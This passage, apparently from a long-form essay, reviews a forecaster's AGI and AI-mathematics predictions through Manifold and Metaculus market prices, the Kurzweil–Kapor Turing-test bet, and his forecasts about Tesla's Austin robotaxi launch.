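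He also thought AI had overtaken him personally. He opened a Manifold question challenging people to find a math problem that he could solve and none of the leading models could, and initially put the probability that no such problem existed at 67%. On his similar question about whether AI was at least as good as technical people who aren't mathematicians across all of mathematics, traders put the probability at only 29% in June 2026.

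One of his puzzles shows how small his advantage had become. Swarna is swimming in a circular lake, and Chuck is on the shore with a chainsaw and can't enter the water. Swarna can outrun him on land, but he runs faster than she swims. How fast must she swim, relative to his running speed c, to reach a point on the shore before he does?

The tempting answer is for her to swim first in a small circle around the centre, where she can get round faster than Chuck can run round the lake. When he is directly opposite her, she swims straight for the nearest shore. If the lake has radius R, her speed is v and Chuck's is c, the circle has a radius of almost Rv/c. She then has about R − Rv/c left to swim, and Chuck has to run half the circumference, πR. She escapes if v is more than c/(π + 1), or about 24% of his speed.

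She can do better by leaving the circle along a tangent, which makes her path longer but moves her landing point further round the shore from Chuck. With k = c/v, she swims R√(1 − 1/k²) while he runs R(π + arccos(1/k)). They arrive together when √(k² − 1) = π + arccos(1/k), which gives k ≈ 4.60, so she needs only about 22% of his speed.

All three leading models fell for the first answer. They found the improvement once someone told them there was one, and Reeves admitted he would have needed the same hint.

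### Mathematics and ordinary work in 2026

FrontierMath had been one of the harder requirements in Reeves's mathematics question. According to Scientific American, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found by April 2025 that o4-mini could solve about 20% of the questions in its first three tiers. He then recruited mathematicians to write a fourth tier that would challenge even academic specialists, and offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. But such tests don't stay hard for long. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Greg Burnham called *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?*

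High benchmark scores alone wouldn't settle Reeves's question. It covers every one-page problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve, and AI must also beat the team on cost and speed. But the 26% price dates from June 2026, and AI has been progressing quickly in mathematics. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* cites one month's progress in the field and asks whether AI is now superhuman at it.

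Like Reeves, two Fields medallists expected great changes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao predicted that mathematics would soon "look and feel altogether different". Akshay Venkatesh agreed that AI's impact would be significant, but worried that mathematicians might lose direct experience of understanding mathematics.

Even the exclusion of research taste may soon matter less. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, recalls that only seven weeks earlier mathematicians were saying that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. Since then, a mathematician had won the Fields Medal and left academia for OpenAI on the same day. The move suggests that one very good mathematician expects the interesting work to be there, but it doesn't show that AI has learned to choose problems.

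Progress in mathematical research might also indicate how soon AI could do other jobs. Shortly after AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned that olympiad contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, whereas serious research takes months or years (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). He tentatively listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the obstacles to autonomous research, and he thought that many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If he was right, an AI that overcomes them in mathematics should also become much better at ordinary work.

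But AI may also get better at mathematics in ways that don't carry over to other work. A proof checker will reject a bad proof however convincing it looks, and the AI can try again. A market report has no such checker. Burnham wrote that designers of new benchmarks have to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts outperforming AI. A test of remote work on which human experts still outperformed AI would probably have to give up easy grading, which is also what made mathematics so suitable for AI.

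## Market prices as evidence about AGI

Reeves has given few numerical forecasts of his own for AGI, but traders on Manifold price his questions every day. He influences these prices by writing the rules and trading, but other people's bets move them too, so they aren't his forecasts.

### Adding up the years

In Reeves's AGI-year market, the implied chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is the sum of the prices for 2028 and every earlier year. In a separate Manifold series, each market is about whether AGI will arrive by a given deadline, so subtracting one deadline's price from the next gives the probability for a single year.

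On May 9, 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3% and its question about AGI before 2028 stood at 15%, which implies a 12% chance that AGI arrives during 2027. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had stood at 29% on April 18. Subtracting the 15% gives a 14% chance for 2028, but the two prices are three weeks apart. If the before-2029 price moved by 3 points in those weeks, the right figure is 11% or 17%. The April price also implies a 71% chance that AGI arrives in 2029 or later, or never. By December 2026, all three prices were more than six months old.

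Reeves's market has been the baseline for these questions since November 2025, but only a NO carries over automatically. If his market resolves YES, the moderators have committed only to "dig into the nitty gritty", and they could still decide on NO. The series also requires a public announcement, which Reeves's rules don't, and one trader expected companies near AGI to have stronger reasons to "go dark". For both reasons, the combined price of the years through 2027 in Reeves's market should be at least 15%. Oddly, the larger market depends on the smaller one. The question about 2028 had 305 traders in May, while Reeves's market had 72 in June.

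Prices in the series were much higher in February 2025, when the blog Forecasting AI Futures recorded 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. The price for AGI before 2028 later fell to 15%. The end of 2025 without AGI explains only part of that fall, since by itself it would have lowered the price to (47 − 14)/(100 − 14), or 38%.

Traders on the 2027 question gave two explanations for the fall. One was that excitement about OpenAI's o3 had worn off. The other was that the creator of the series had left Manifold, so moderators would decide the outcome and would be "predictably more conservative". If the second is right, some of the fall is unrelated to AI. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes experts lengthening their timelines during 2025, then shortening them sharply as evidence of acceleration accumulated. The spring prices date from after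 experts began shortening their timelines, which makes the prices look rather cautious.

At least one participant was an AI, an account that described itself as three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 running on their own since February. It argued that the 2027 deadline was too early because systems like itself had no persistent learning.

### A bet on the Turing test

Reeves's most heavily traded open question concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil (2002) explained in *A wager on the Turing test* that he expects a computer to pass the test by 2029 and that Kapor doesn't. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to charity.

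The price on Kurzweil's side of the bet has barely moved. Manifold's *AGI When?* quoted it at 58% in April 2025, and Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed it at 52% on November 4, 2025. In June 2026 it was 54%. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the same bet, and the forecast of its 525 participants was 85% on October 30, 2025.

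News can't explain a gap of 33 points between prices five days apart. Wording probably can't either, because a separate Manifold question with the same title as Barnett's stood at 55%. Doubt that anyone would run the test properly also seems unlikely to explain the gap. Such doubt should have lowered the price most on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves YES only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, but that question was at 60% in July 2025.

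The long wait for a payout is a better candidate for explaining the gap. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure could have bought YES shares at 0.52, each worth 0.85 on average, and waited just over four years. That is a return of about 12.5% a year, which might not tempt a trader who can double their mana in a week on another market. But the wait also discourages traders who think the price is too high. One who put the true chance at 30% would have paid 0.48 for a NO share worth 0.70 on average, a return of about 9.5% a year. The wait can therefore explain why nobody corrects a wrong price, but not why the price is low in the first place.

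The remaining differences are in who forecasts on each site and how the site combines their views. Metaculus uses a model that gives some forecasters more weight than others, whereas on Manifold a few large traders can outweigh hundreds of small ones. The sites' forecasts also differ beyond this bet. For Barnett's harder, adversarial test, the Metaculus median in autumn 2025 was May 2029. On Manifold, *AGI When?*, whose suggested standard is either Barnett's rules or the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, gave an expected year of 2046 in May 2026.

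An expected year is an average, so a few very late possibilities can make it much later than the median. But 2046 is still hard to reconcile with Manifold's own price on the bet. If the test has a 54% chance of being passed by 2029, the remaining 46% of outcomes would have to average about 2066, and the question closes in 2050. Either traders have Barnett's harder test in mind or one of the two prices is badly wrong.

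None of these figures is a probability of AGI in Reeves's sense, since his rules make a Turing test neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Life-changing AI without AGI

Reeves has also run markets on AI's effects on the world, which he keeps separate from AGI. One asked whether AI would have a "sudden trillion+ dollar impact" by the end of 2023. It has resolved, almost certainly to NO, since Accrue gives its last price as 1%. Another asks whether AI will be life-changing for "muggles", presumably people with no special interest in technology, by the end of 2029. Its price was 77% in June 2026.

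Traders therefore expect AI to transform ordinary life well before they expect AGI. Suppose they gave AGI a 45% chance by the end of 2029, which is generous given that they put it at 29% by the end of 2028. Even if AGI were certain to transform ordinary life, at least 32 of the 77 percentage points would have to come from futures in which AI transforms it without being AGI. The share is larger if AGI could arrive quietly, as Drexler thought it might.

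Reeves's market on whether OpenAI will reach $100 billion of revenue in 2028 stood at 59% in June. A company could earn that much by selling tools to workers who keep their jobs, even if no drop-in remote worker exists.

These questions also have problems. The first would have resolved NO if a large impact had built up gradually or come in 2024. "Life-changing" is even vaguer, since two people who use a chatbot every day might disagree about whether it has changed their lives.

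### Betting under rules that are still changing

Reeves told people not to trade in the AGI-year market until its rules were ready. They traded anyway, so he made the warnings bolder and added "[WIP]", for work in progress, to the title. Reeves was betting in the market himself, and several traders objected. One withdrew a small stake because deciding the outcome would involve judgment calls. Another wrote that the creator of such a subjective market shouldn't trade in it. Primer wanted a provisional market for working out the rules. Reeves would then cancel it and open the real one, perhaps with someone else in charge.

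Reeves admitted that he created markets mostly so that he could bet in them. He said he would trust Scott Alexander, for example, to settle a market fairly even if Alexander had a stake in it. If anything, he thought, Alexander would lean against his own side for fear of seeming biased. Reeves thought that defining a question and settling it fairly were so difficult that removing the creator's stake hardly helped, and he preferred a creator who trades but explains everything to one with no stake and vague rules. As in his mathematics market, he promised to let someone else make the final decision if needed. He also raised another user's idea of putting a red exclamation mark on markets whose creators hold a position.

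Reeves thought a market certain to be cancelled would be worse than his own, since cautious traders could wait. He suggested that Primer open a rival AGI market. Traders could then use a third market, on whether the two would resolve differently, to insure themselves against his mistakes.

This is a decent answer to the fear that Reeves might cheat, but it doesn't address his advantage in information. While he is choosing between DeepMind's "competent" and "virtuoso" levels, he has a better idea than anyone else of which he will pick, and he could profit from that even if he acts honestly.

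Unfinished rules also make the price hard to interpret. Suppose traders see a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 under the "competent" level and a 10% chance under "virtuoso", and think Reeves is equally likely to choose either. The prices through 2028 will add up to 20%, which isn't anyone's forecast under either definition.

### Play money and the end of the world

Manifold's users can buy mana with real money, but as AI Impacts noted in 2024, they can't withdraw it, only donate it to charity. A trader who is sure a price is wrong therefore has less reason to correct it than they would on a real-money site.

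A trader on the 2027 question argued that the only reasonable bet is NO, because if AGI arrives "we're all done for anyways" and mana won on YES would be useless. Another trader assured him that he would still be alive and well, but the argument applies to some extent even to people who don't expect to die.

Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI at p and thinks that mana will be worth only a fraction v of its present value if AGI arrives. The trader breaks even on a YES share bought at price q when pv(1 − q) = (1 − p)q. If p is 30% and v is one half, q is about 18%, so a market of traders who all believe in a 30% chance would show 18%. Dollar markets have the same problem, because money would be useless to traders if AI killed them and might matter less to them if AI made them rich.

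Real-money markets can also have ambiguous rules. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week* that a Polymarket question about Tesla's driverless taxis had drawn $7.2 million in bets. The service was already running, but the YES bets were about to expire worthless because the launch hadn't met the question's criteria.

### Tesla's robotaxis as a check on Reeves

Nobody can score Reeves's AGI forecasts yet, but he also made a forecast about the same taxis with a clear deadline. In April 2025 he wrote in AGI Friday that he was staking his credibility on Tesla not launching robotaxis with "actual level 4 autonomy" in Austin, Texas, that June, July or August. At level 2, a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over instantly. At level 3, the person can read a book until the car signals them to take over. At level 4, nobody needs to sit in the driver's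 seat, and the car stops safely if it can't handle a situation.

Reeves added that Tesla would reach level 4 only after adopting the things Musk had mocked its competitor Waymo for using, including radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. He allowed that he might be wrong, recalling that he had lost mana by underestimating Musk before. A reader pointed out that Tesla planned to start with only 10 to 20 cars, few enough that it could still claim victory.

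Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin on June 22, 2025, with the driver's seat empty and a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*, which required level 4 autonomy by the end of June, resolved NO on July 3. Reeves kept open his own Manifold market, *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), where he wrote that the monitors were a complication no one had anticipated.

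His tentative rule was that a car was not level 4 if a monitor had to watch the road constantly with a finger on an emergency brake, even if they never used it. A car that would hit a child running into the road needs a supervisor, even if no child runs into the road that summer.

The trader Christopher Randles thought the monitors' presence showed that Tesla needed them for safety. Reeves wasn't convinced, because a touchscreen seemed too slow to prevent the worst crashes. Randles answered that slowing down is nearly always the right response to danger, and that Tesla moved its staff back to the driver's seat for motorway trips, where reactions matter most. Another trader, Markos Giannopoulos, argued throughout that a robotaxi service had launched in June.

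In the summer of 2025, Reeves cited a price of 19% in AGI Friday as a sign of growing scepticism, and joked that he would have to burn the newsletter to the ground if Tesla succeeded. The price was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had written the market's rules and some of its traders had presumably read his arguments for NO. The price was down to 4% on Manifold by October 13. It was 9% in May 2026 and 14% on June 10. Reeves had said he would presume NO on June 22 if Tesla still hadn't been open about remote operation.

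In January 2026, in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, Reeves admitted that he had expected no launch at all, "so my credibility takes a hit there". He wrote that he would be "officially super wrong" if Tesla reached level 4 without lidar by that summer. He wanted to amend the lidar forecast to say "or at least another year or so of overall AI progress".

Later he collected his dated predictions in a comment on James Grugett's Manifold question, *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?*, and linked to the comment from his own market. In the comment he told readers to treat the amendment as "cope". The list also shows that in July 2025 he was only just over 50% confident in his theory that Tesla was staging controlled demonstrations while it caught up.

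By May 2026, Reeves had bought a Tesla and judged its self-driving to be between levels 3 and 4, with caveats about the hardware, software and driving conditions. He reported in AGI Friday that, according to letters to a US senator, nobody was monitoring the robotaxis remotely in real time. This removed one of his main suspicions.

He counted five or six accidents that were the robotaxis' fault in about 2 million miles, or one every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. His range for human drivers was one every 100,000 to 500,000 miles. But with only five accidents, a standard 95% interval runs from about one per 170,000 miles to one per 1.2 million, and Reeves said there wasn't enough data to be sure.

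The prediction with the deadline was probably right. Musk had expected to offer rides to about half the US population by the end of 2025, and Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) described how far Tesla still was from that goal in June 2026. But Reeves was wrong that nothing would launch, and his claim about lidar came close to failing within 13 months.

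Reeves deserves only modest credit for the part he got right, because Musk had missed so many earlier deadlines that anyone who routinely bet against the next one would have done well. His mistake about lidar is more relevant to AGI. He thought self-driving cars would need it, and general progress in AI made it look unnecessary, much as happened with his tests for AGI.

Reeves drew the comparison himself on Manifold in April 2026. Progress in both fields sometimes reminded him of Zeno's paradox, in which a runner keeps covering half the remaining distance and never arrives. One or two more leaps always seemed sure to be enough, but then turned out not to be. He didn't think this would go on forever, but he found it "shockingly difficult to predict how soon" it would end.
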